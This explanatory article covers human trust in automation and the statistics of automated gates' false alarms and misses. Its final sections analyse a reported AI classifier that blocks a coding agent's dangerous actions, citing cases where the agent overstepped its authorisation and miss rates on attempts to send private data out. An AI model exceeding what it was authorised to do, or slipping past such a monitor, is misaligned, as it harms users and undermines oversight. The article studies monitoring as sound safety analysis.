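# Human trust in automated systems: why people accept, ignore or bypass the decisions of AI and automated gates

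## Trust, reliance and the errors an automated gate can make

Human trust in automation is studied in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with machines. The subject developed around autopilots, control rooms and factory controllers, where operators must decide how much to rely on equipment that is usually but not always right. People now face the same decision with web browsers, hospital software, payment systems and AI agents, which are programs that do things like edit files or send email on someone's behalf. Some people follow an automated system when they should overrule it, while others ignore it when it is right or find a way around it.

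Many of these decisions take place at an automated gate, a check that runs before an action and warns, asks for approval, blocks the action, or redirects it to something safer.

### Four forms of gate

The mildest gates warn. A parking sensor beeps as a car backs towards a wall, but the driver can keep going. A gate that asks holds the action until the person answers. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Google's Chrome browser would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, starting with version 154, scheduled for October 2026. A gate that blocks stops the action without offering a choice, as when a bank's fraud check declines a card at the till. A gate that redirects sends the request somewhere safer. OpenAI (2025) described a router in ChatGPT that passes the parts of a conversation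 showing signs of acute distress to another model, aiming to give a quicker and more helpful reply.

One product can combine several forms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026* explained that the browser tries an encrypted connection first and prompts the user only if the site does not support one. The redirect needs nothing from the user, so people see only the prompt.

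Trust still matters when an automated gate blocks an action. A customer whose card is declined at the till has no say in the block, but she can pay with another card, and if the declines keep coming for no good reason, she may stop carrying the first one. This is a workaround, meaning any way of getting the task done that avoids the gate.

### Trust is an attitude, and behaviour is something else

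Researchers before 2004 had defined trust in incompatible ways. Some called it an expectation, some a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and some the resulting state of vulnerability. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of the field by John Lee and Katrina See, industrial engineers at the University of Iowa, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person.

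They borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to connect trust with behaviour. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

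A log of clicks therefore can't be used as a measure of how much people trust a gate. A clerk who obeys every warning may believe the warnings, fear a reprimand, or have found that obeying is the quickest way to clear the screen. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems and considers other attitudes alongside trust. Complacency and trust can lead to the same click, but in the paper's scheme complacency combines a positive feeling with little mental effort, while trust combines it with an appropriate amount.

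What gives people reason to trust a machine in the first place? Lee and See, following earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, name three grounds:

- Performance is what the automation does: its record, its predictability, its ability at the task in hand.
- Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

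In the declined card example, a customer who has seen the bank stop two real thefts has grounds for trust in the check's performance. If she knows that the check compares each purchase with her usual spending, she also has grounds in its process, and can work out that it will make mistakes when she is on holiday abroad. Her grounds in its purpose depend on whether she thinks the bank built it to protect her or to cut its own losses. Lee and See argue that people also infer one ground from another, and that trust suffers when these inferences conflict, much as it does when a manager professes good intentions but acts otherwise.

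### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley (1997) defined the standard terms for what people do with automation. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it properly or make biased decisions. One such bias, automation bias, is acting on a recommendation, or on the lack of one, instead of looking at the evidence. Disuse means neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who have to work with the automation.

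Lee and See's review describes a clear case of misuse, in which the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing their potential benefits.

Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that designers had often set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how common the danger was. By that argument, the designers share the blame when a worker mutes an alarm, and may deserve more of it than the worker. Abuse can also promote both misuse and disuse. If a company adds a confirmation box to every routine action, some staff will probably click through without reading, while others look for a setting that turns the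 boxes off.

Calling trust "too much" or "too little" requires a standard, however. Patrik Schuler's 2024 University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, cites one from Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which compares the machine's accuracy with the operator's. Distrusting a machine that is more accurate than its operator counts as disuse, and trusting one that is less accurate counts as misuse. This standard is handy but coarse, because a machine that is less accurate overall may still catch dangers the operator misses, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake the machine makes.

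### The four outcomes of a detector

Inside most gates is a detector that sorts cases into dangerous and harmless. It can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Schuler works through an example of 100 cases, 40 of them dangerous:

| | Danger present (40 cases) | No danger (60 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (56 cases) | 32 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Silence (44 cases) | 8 misses | 36 correct silences |

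A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on something harmless. A miss, or false negative, is a danger that the detector lets through. Three fractions describe this detector:

- Hit rate, the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm: 32 / (32 + 8) = 0.80.
- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true: 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57.
- Negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct: 36 / (36 + 8) = 0.82.

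Suppose the vendor correctly tells a customer that the gate catches 80 per cent of dangerous cases. The customer would be wrong to conclude that any given alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being true. The gate catches 32 of the 40 dangerous cases, which is 80 per cent, but it raises 56 alarms in total, so the chance that an alarm is true is 32 out of 56, or 57 per cent.

A gate can have a perfect hit rate and a poor positive predictive value, or the reverse. If it sounded an alarm on all 100 cases, its hit rate would be 1.00, but only 40 of its 100 alarms would be true. If it sounded only one alarm, on a real danger, its positive predictive value would be 1.00, but it would miss 39 of the 40 dangers.

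Overall accuracy is no substitute for the separate figures. Schuler's detector is right in 68 cases out of 100, but a broken gate that never raised an alarm would be right in 60, because 60 per cent of the cases are harmless. The negative predictive value should be compared with the same baseline. When the detector stays silent, the probability that a case is safe rises from 0.60 to 0.82, but nearly one silent case in five is still dangerous.

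The base rate, the share of cases that are dangerous, is 40 per cent here. That suits a laboratory, but most real hazards are far rarer. As hazards become rarer, a smaller share of alarms are true, even if the hit rate stays the same. OpenAI, for instance, contrasts hundreds of millions of safe ChatGPT interactions a day with the "much rarer cases" that need caution.

### Compliance and reliance

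A person at a gate gets only an alarm or silence, and must decide how to respond. Compliance is acting as the system says when it raises an alarm. Reliance is taking no precaution while the system is silent, because the person takes silence to mean it is safe. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the possibility that these are two separate responses, and Joachim Meyer built an analysis of warning systems on that idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

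Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish compliance from reliance by where the operator's attention goes. A compliant operator quickly turns from the current task to the alarm, true or false, and starts to respond. A reliant operator continues with other work and counts on an alarm to sound if something goes wrong. Lee and See, like many others, use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, so "depending on the system" is a safer phrase for that general sense.

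*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested an analysis in which a rational user's compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value. The rows of the table show why. After an alarm, the case must be one of the 56 in the alarm row, so the eight misses don't affect the chance that the alarm is correct. If there is no alarm, the case is one of the 44 in the silence row, so the 24 false alarms don't affect the chance that the silence is correct.

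Most users also have some evidence of their own: the look of the email, the sound of the engine. Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, to combine that evidence with the gate's output. The user needs a threshold, which states how many times likelier her evidence must be under danger than under no danger before she treats the case as dangerous. The best threshold is

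(probability of no danger / probability of danger) × (value at stake in a harmless case / value at stake in a dangerous case),

where the value at stake is the difference between judging the case rightly and judging it wrongly. In their experiments a correct answer earned one point, rejecting a good item cost one, and passing a defective item cost two, so the values at stake were 2 and 3.

With those values and Schuler's detector, the threshold is 60/40 × 2/3 = 1 without a gate. It falls to 24/32 × 2/3 = 0.5 after an alarm and rises to 36/8 × 2/3 = 3 after silence. If the user's errors and the gate's are independent, she should act on an alarm even when her own evidence favours "harmless" by less than two to one. In silence, she should act only if her evidence favours danger by more than three to one. Wiczorek and colleagues found that real people only partly separate their responses to alarms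 from their responses to silence.

### Calibrated trust

In Lee and See's account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trusting the automation more than its capability warrants (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trusting it less (distrust) can lead to disuse. Ergonomics specialists have tried to achieve this match since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026).

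Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong for individual functions. If a gate catches nearly every known virus but hardly any fake invoices, a user who trusts it moderately for everything trusts it too little on viruses and too much on invoices. Lee and See therefore add two further properties. Resolution is how closely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. Specificity is high when trust depends on the particular function or the conditions of the moment, and low when it applies to the system as a whole.

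In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, people doing the same job trusted an automatic classifier too little in one condition and the right amount in another. Sixty students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was sound or defective, aided by a red or green light from the classifier. The judgement was hard for half the students and easier for the rest, and everyone worked with both an accurate classifier and a poor one. Students with the hard judgement gave the accurate classifier far too little weight. The gap between the cutoffs they applied after red and after green averaged 2.0, against an optimum of 3.9. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they told sound items from defective ones, was 2.0 with the classifier's help, while the classifier alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. Students with the easier judgement averaged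 a gap of 0.7 with the poor classifier, which was exactly the optimum.

A campaign to raise trust across that laboratory would have helped the students who trusted a good classifier too little, but harmed those who already trusted a poor one as little as it deserved. The aim is therefore trust that matches the system's reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, likewise argues that people have to recognise when a system is reliable and adapt, and that raising their average trust does not achieve this. For AI tools in legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reduces the goal to how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

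Both rates can be measured only if someone can tell which outputs were correct. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise researchers for applying calibration to decisions where no one can tell. They imagine a hiker whose software correctly recommends the shorter path. The path has no trees for shelter, a storm worsens, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The software was right about the distance, but the hiker's trust in it is little help in judging whether the path was a good choice.

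Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and many gates handle such problems. A bank, for example, usually learns soon whether a thief made a payment. Decisions at an AI agent's approval prompt, where a person allows or denies one action before the agent carries it out, can be harder to score. Whether deleting a folder does harm depends on what its owner wants to keep, and the owner may not have thought about that before the prompt appears.

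## How trust forms, falls and recovers

People revise their trust in a system as they gain experience, so their trust can match its reliability one month and not the next. For example, a firm might install an automated payment gate that checks each supplier invoice and holds any that look fraudulent until an accounts clerk approves or rejects them. On the first morning, she already trusts the gate to some degree, before she has seen it work.

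### What the user brings along

In *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (2015), Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013 in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. They sorted the differences in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind, which varies with factors such as culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the difficulty of the task and the person's workload and mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, from its reputation or from using it.

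All three affect the clerk. She may be wary of software in general, yet rely on the gate at the end of the month, when 200 invoices are waiting. If a friend at another firm has complained about the same product, she starts with a low opinion of it. Alarcon and Capiola write that personal differences also affect how people interpret what a system shows them, so two clerks could watch the same gate and form different beliefs about it.

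*The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, similarly divides the sources of trust in AI into those that belong to the user, those that belong to the context, and those that change over time. It also lists institutional and transitive trust among the bases of trust, which suggests that people can trust a system because of who backs it or who recommends it.

Kristin Schaefer and colleagues estimated how much such factors matter in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). They took 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from another 16. Across all factors, the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations (g), was 0.48, and the average correlation was 0.34. They class both as medium effects.

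In group comparisons, features of the automation and features of the person had similar effect sizes for trust (g = 0.53 and 0.49). But the correlations with trust were 0.41 for the automation and 0.16 for the person, which makes the system look much more important than its user. Schaefer and colleagues found too few results on the environment to calculate any effect size, so their analysis doesn't show how much the clerk's month-end rush matters.

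A newer analysis gives a finer breakdown for AI. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effects from 120 studies and corrected the correlations for measurement error. Some of the results were:

| Factor | Correlation with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| How able people think the AI is | 0.70 |
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 |
| Social influence | 0.57 |
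| Quality of the information the AI gives | 0.37 |
| Transparency of the AI's rules and logic | 0.26 |
| General propensity to trust | 0.25 |
| How well the AI performs its task | 0.24 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 |
| Risk of the task | 0.03 |

Social influence here means the user's belief that people who matter to her think she should use the AI. Its correlation with trust is more than twice that of the AI's performance, so the clerk's manager may affect her early trust more than the gate's record does. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people often report their attitudes and their trust in the same questionnaire, which can inflate the link between them. Yu found that performance had a correlation with trust of 0.36 in correlational studies but 0.15 in experiments. The correlation was also weaker for people's behavior (0.14) than for their reported attitudes (0.28).

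The gap between perceived ability (0.70) and performance (0.24) is partly a matter of definition, since believing that a system is able is close to trusting it. The gap may also arise because performance can only affect trust if people notice it. The clerk sees every invoice the gate holds, but she may not hear about a fraudulent one it let through until months later, if ever.

### Stated and observed accuracy

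The first thing a user learns about a system is often an accuracy figure from its developers. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how long such a figure matters. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their own.

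The researchers told some people that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. The figures were true because the team had built four models with those scores. The team chose 40 events on which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw the same advice. After 20 events, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

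A higher stated accuracy made people switch to the model's prediction more often and report more trust in it. The effect shrank after they saw the feedback screen, but it did not disappear. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

Yin and colleagues then varied the accuracy that people saw. When the model got everything right in the first half, its stated accuracy still affected trust, but when it got only 55 per cent right, the stated accuracy had little or no effect afterwards. In a third experiment, observed accuracy changed people's trust whatever figure they had heard beforehand.

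An exploratory analysis of the same data suggests that people compared the model with themselves. They tended to trust it more after learning that it had beaten them, unless it had also fallen well short of its stated accuracy. A vendor who overstates a system's accuracy may therefore lose trust that the system's real record would have earned.

Other ways of describing accuracy seem to add less. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced trust more than the confidence levels of its predictions did. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure. People understood the figure better but did not necessarily make better use of the system.

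These experiments gave people a score, which users of a gate rarely get. The clerk has to form her own impression invoice by invoice, and some errors will affect it more than others.

### How errors move trust

The classic study of trust over time is John Lee and Neville Moray's *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave the controls on automatic or take over by hand. Their trust rose steadily as they worked with the plant, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered soon afterwards. Lee and Moray modelled these changes as a time series in which trust at any moment depends on earlier trust as well as on the plant's performance and faults, so a single event changes trust without resetting it.

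Failures seem to affect trust more than successes do. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Kun Yu and colleagues that found this effect when people used an automated quality monitor to find faulty items on a fictional production line. The participants still judged the monitor's accuracy correctly, and their trust settled at a level that corresponded to it.

An invented example shows what such an imbalance could do to the clerk's trust, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose that each correct decision closes a twentieth of the gap between her trust and 1, while each error removes a fifth of the trust she has. If she starts at 0.80, one error takes her to 0.64, and she needs 12 correct decisions in a row to get back. A gate that is right 80 per cent of the time has only about a 7 per cent chance of getting the next 12 decisions all correct. Her trust would drift down to an average of about 0.50.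 If errors and successes had carried equal weight, it would have averaged 0.80, the same as the gate's accuracy. Real people don't follow such a simple rule, and Kun Yu's participants evidently did better than this.

Early errors can do particular damage to trust, partly because one mistake in the first five decisions gives a system a record of 80 per cent, while one in the first hundred gives it 99 per cent. A user who gives up after five decisions never sees the next 95. Munjal Desai and colleagues, in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), asked people to report their trust while operating a robot. Early drops in the robot's reliability lowered trust, but the loss did not show up in questionnaires at the end of a run. A firm that surveys its staff after a year could likewise miss a loss of trust in the first week.

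Trust also depends on whether the user could have got the answer right herself. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006), Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had participants search for targets with the help of an imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed on easy cases, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard cases too, and they performed worse overall. People whose aid failed only on hard cases were more willing to accept its help.

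It is reasonable to infer that a human colleague who can't do easy work probably can't do hard work either. The inference is less reliable for machines, because what is easy for a person may be hard for software. The payment gate might pass an invoice with an obviously misspelt company name, yet catch a one-digit change in a bank account number that the clerk would not have noticed. If she ignores its warnings after seeing it miss the name, she loses its help with the errors she is least able to catch herself.

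### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have argued for a decade about whether people judge machines too harshly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In three, participants used details from past business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

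Most participants completed a practice round before the forecasts that counted. Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to see the results of the model, a human forecaster, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one experiment was someone else.

The model beat the human forecasters every time. The humans made 15 to 29 per cent more error in forecasts about the students, and 90 to 97 per cent more in forecasts about the airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters in the practice round, 83 per cent saw the model do better, but as a group they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency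 to choose the human.

People who had seen the model's results also had less confidence in it. In the first experiment, those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 for those who had seen neither the model's results nor their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had not practised and 2.47 among those who had seen their own errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

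The effect was larger in the first student experiment than in the airline experiments, where the model had a much bigger advantage. When the test results comparing people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model are converted into correlations, they come to about 0.38 in the student experiment and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model forecast better, the effect in the smaller airline experiment was no longer statistically significant. A large, visible advantage may therefore partly protect trust in a system, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

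Unrealistic expectations probably contributed to the loss of confidence in the model. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of it expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had watched it still expected about 15. Some of the lost confidence was therefore a fair correction, but that correction doesn't explain why people abandoned the model for a forecaster who was worse and whom they thought less likely to make a perfect prediction.

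Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight on advice measures how far people move their estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", close to the true 164. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26). The 119 researchers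 who were asked to predict the result for romantic attraction expected people to prefer human advice.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without showing anyone the model's past performance. Given a choice between the model and another participant, 88 per cent chose the model, while 66 per cent chose it over their own forecast. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own judgement. That attachment was even stronger among 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. Given the same algorithmic advice as members of the public, they made less accurate forecasts.

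The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, and at that stage people in the 2015 experiments also preferred the model or were indifferent. The disagreement is about how people respond after seeing an error, and the evidence on that is mixed. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Jaap Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

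Later reviews examine when people prefer algorithms to humans, rather than whether they like or dislike algorithms in general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be personal. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50.

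By that account, people are likely to accept a payment gate, because few want personal treatment when invoices are checked for forgery. They would resist a gate that decides whether an employee's reasons for sick leave are good enough, even if it were accurate. The theory covers preferences between AI and humans, but it explains less about how a user's view changes after the gate has wrongly held her invoices for a month.

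*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a mild average aversion among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. Results varied so widely that a new study would be expected to find anything from a strong aversion of 1.20 to a preference for AI of 0.78. The paper describes resistance as dependent on context, changing quickly, and often a product of how researchers study it. Capability also recurs in other reviews. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) lists it among the characteristics that influence acceptance of AI, and *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

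### Letting people adjust the output

If people dislike being stuck with a machine's mistakes, a little control might make them more willing to use it. To test this, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict 20 pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. Others could use the model and overrule it on 10 of the 20 pupils, and a further group could use it and adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

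Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more likely to use a model to forecast pupils' percentile scores if they could change its forecasts. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 73 per cent when they could overrule it on ten pupils and 76 per cent when they could make small adjustments. Those who could make small adjustments moved the forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average, less than half of what they were allowed. Both groups that could change the forecasts were also more accurate than the group that could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

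In a later experiment, people seemed to want some control, but the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference to their choices. In another, tight limits on adjustment led to better forecasts in the long run, after people had received feedback, and left them about as satisfied as unlimited freedom did.

Designers of payment gates can't directly copy the freedom to change a forecast from 60 to 63, because a payment either goes through or doesn't. The nearest equivalent might be letting the clerk set, within limits, the amount below which the gate doesn't stop payments to regular suppliers. Even this small freedom is risky, because thieves can learn to stay under that amount. In the forecasting experiments, nobody was trying to exploit the adjustments, and a bad one cost a participant part of a five-dollar bonus.

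### Repairing trust after an error

An automated gate will eventually hold an important payment for no good reason, and the clerk using it will trust it less. Explaining why the system might err can help preserve trust. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had told them why it might err, for instance because a shadow can be shaped like a person.

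This kind of reason describes the system's general weaknesses rather than explaining a single decision. People who knew why the detector might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted. A reason for errors can make them seem excusable without making them rarer. A more useful reason would help the clerk predict where the next error will occur. If she knows that the gate is unreliable on suppliers who have recently changed banks, she can check those holds carefully and trust the gate on the rest.

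Apologies have been less effective at restoring trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. An apology may make users more patient after the first error, but it gives them no evidence that the next decision will be better.

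Renewed good performance gives users evidence that they can trust a system again. Lee and Moray's operators regained their trust fairly soon after a fault, but they worked with the plant throughout and could see how it was running. Their recovery time can't be used as a standard for an office. Recovery probably depends less on the number of days than on how many correct decisions the user sees and how much weight she gives them.

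When people have stopped using a gate, their trust may not recover even after it is repaired. If the clerk now approves every held invoice without reading it, she has no way of knowing that the vendor has fixed the fault, so her trust stays where the last error she noticed left it. The firm could help by regularly showing her how many frauds the gate has caught and how many invoices it has wrongly held since the repair. In the speed-dating experiments, a single screen of results was enough to change people's trust. These counts could also lower her trust, as they should if the repair has failed.

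## Working out how many alarms will be false, and where to set the threshold

Before anyone uses a gate, its designer can estimate what share of its alarms will be true. The estimate needs the hit rate, the base rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the gate flags.

### The share of true alarms

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

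This is still hits divided by all alarms, written with rates instead of counts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives error rates for a working gate. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, an AI classifier replaces most approval prompts and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence, and the gate blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

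Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use of the agent and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The full check flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 checked actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 harmless. The full check blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 of the harmless ones, so 83 of its 483 blocks, or 17 per cent, are correct. The first stage alone would catch 93 dangerous actions but also flag about 8,490 harmless ones. The result changes greatly with the base rate:

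| Share of actions that are dangerous | True alarms, full check | True alarms, first stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

A quick way to compare detectors is to divide each one's hit rate by its false-alarm rate. The result is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous. It is about 11 for the first stage and 208 for the full check, so most of the full check's alarms are true only if more than about one action in 210 is dangerous.

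When dangerous actions are rare, catching more of them does little to raise the share of alarms that are true. If the full check caught every dangerous action, the 17 per cent in the middle row would rise only to 20 per cent. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 29 per cent.

### False blocks over a working session

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can make a false block likely during a session, because an agent may take hundreds of actions. If errors are independent, the chance that 200 harmless actions all pass the check is 0.996 to the power of 200, or 45 per cent, so the user has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block. If the check used only its first stage, she could expect about 17 false blocks.

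Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an unusual project can trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Fewer sessions would then contain a false block, but some would contain several. Anthropic's gate stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but clustering could make them happen regularly.

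### How firm the inputs are

The base rates in the table are assumptions. Anthropic gives no figure for how often its agents attempt something dangerous, and such a figure would be hard to obtain because dangerous actions that go unnoticed can't be counted.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, going from the low end of that range to the high end lowers the share of alarms that are true only from 19 to 15 per cent, but it more than triples the number of dangerous actions that get through. The miss rate also depends on the kind of danger. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, the full check missed 5.7 per cent.

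The false-alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, but all of it is Anthropic's internal traffic. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted, and users must list any other trusted servers and storage. A firm that skips this step may see more false blocks. If its false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, only 8 per cent of its alarms would be true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

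### The cost rule

Whether 17 per cent is good enough depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything the gate can observe. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × the cost of a false block. The expected cost of allowing it is p × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

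p > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss).

This is another form of the threshold in Schuler's example, where the values at stake were 2 and 3. In that example, the user should therefore treat a case as dangerous when its probability of danger exceeds 2/5.

A correctly set threshold can still produce a high share of false alarms. If wrongly holding an invoice costs a firm $20 and paying a fraudulent one costs $1,980, the firm should hold any invoice with more than a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Among invoices just above that threshold, about 99 holds in 100 will be false alarms, but the firm will still save money.

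The rule assumes that the gate produces a probability for each case. Many gates offer only a few settings, and the designer has to compare their total costs. With Anthropic's error rates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the cheapest policy is:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Allow everything |
| 5 to 780 | Full check |
| 780 to 13,800 | First stage alone |
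| More than 13,800 | Block everything |

The boundary at 780 comes from comparing the two versions of the check. Per 100,000 actions, dropping the second stage would prevent about ten more misses and cause about 8,090 more false blocks, or roughly 780 false blocks for each miss prevented. This estimate is loose because the two versions' miss rates differ by about five of the 52 test cases.

Anthropic limits the disruption from a false block by telling the agent why it was blocked. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false block usually means one retry. If a retry costs five cents, the table shows that using the first stage alone is less expensive once a miss costs more than $39. A deleted database would surely cost more than that, yet Anthropic runs both stages.

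### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each decision as separate from the next, but false blocks change how people behave afterwards. In Schuler's meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, people more often followed alarms without checking them as the share of true alarms rose, and checked the evidence more often as the automation got worse. Claude Code users can go further and turn off all permission prompts with one setting. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise use that setting. If false blocks lead them to use it anyway, neither auto mode nor a permission prompt will stop the next dangerous action.

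Suppose, as an invented example, that each false block has a 1 per cent chance of making the user switch the gate off for her next 1,000 actions. On average, one of those actions is dangerous, and the full check would have had an 83 per cent chance of catching it. Each false block therefore causes an average of 0.01 × 0.83, or 0.0083, extra misses, as well as a retry. Even if the retry does almost no harm, a miss is then at most about 120 times as harmful as a false block, which puts the gate back in the range where the full check does the least harm overall.

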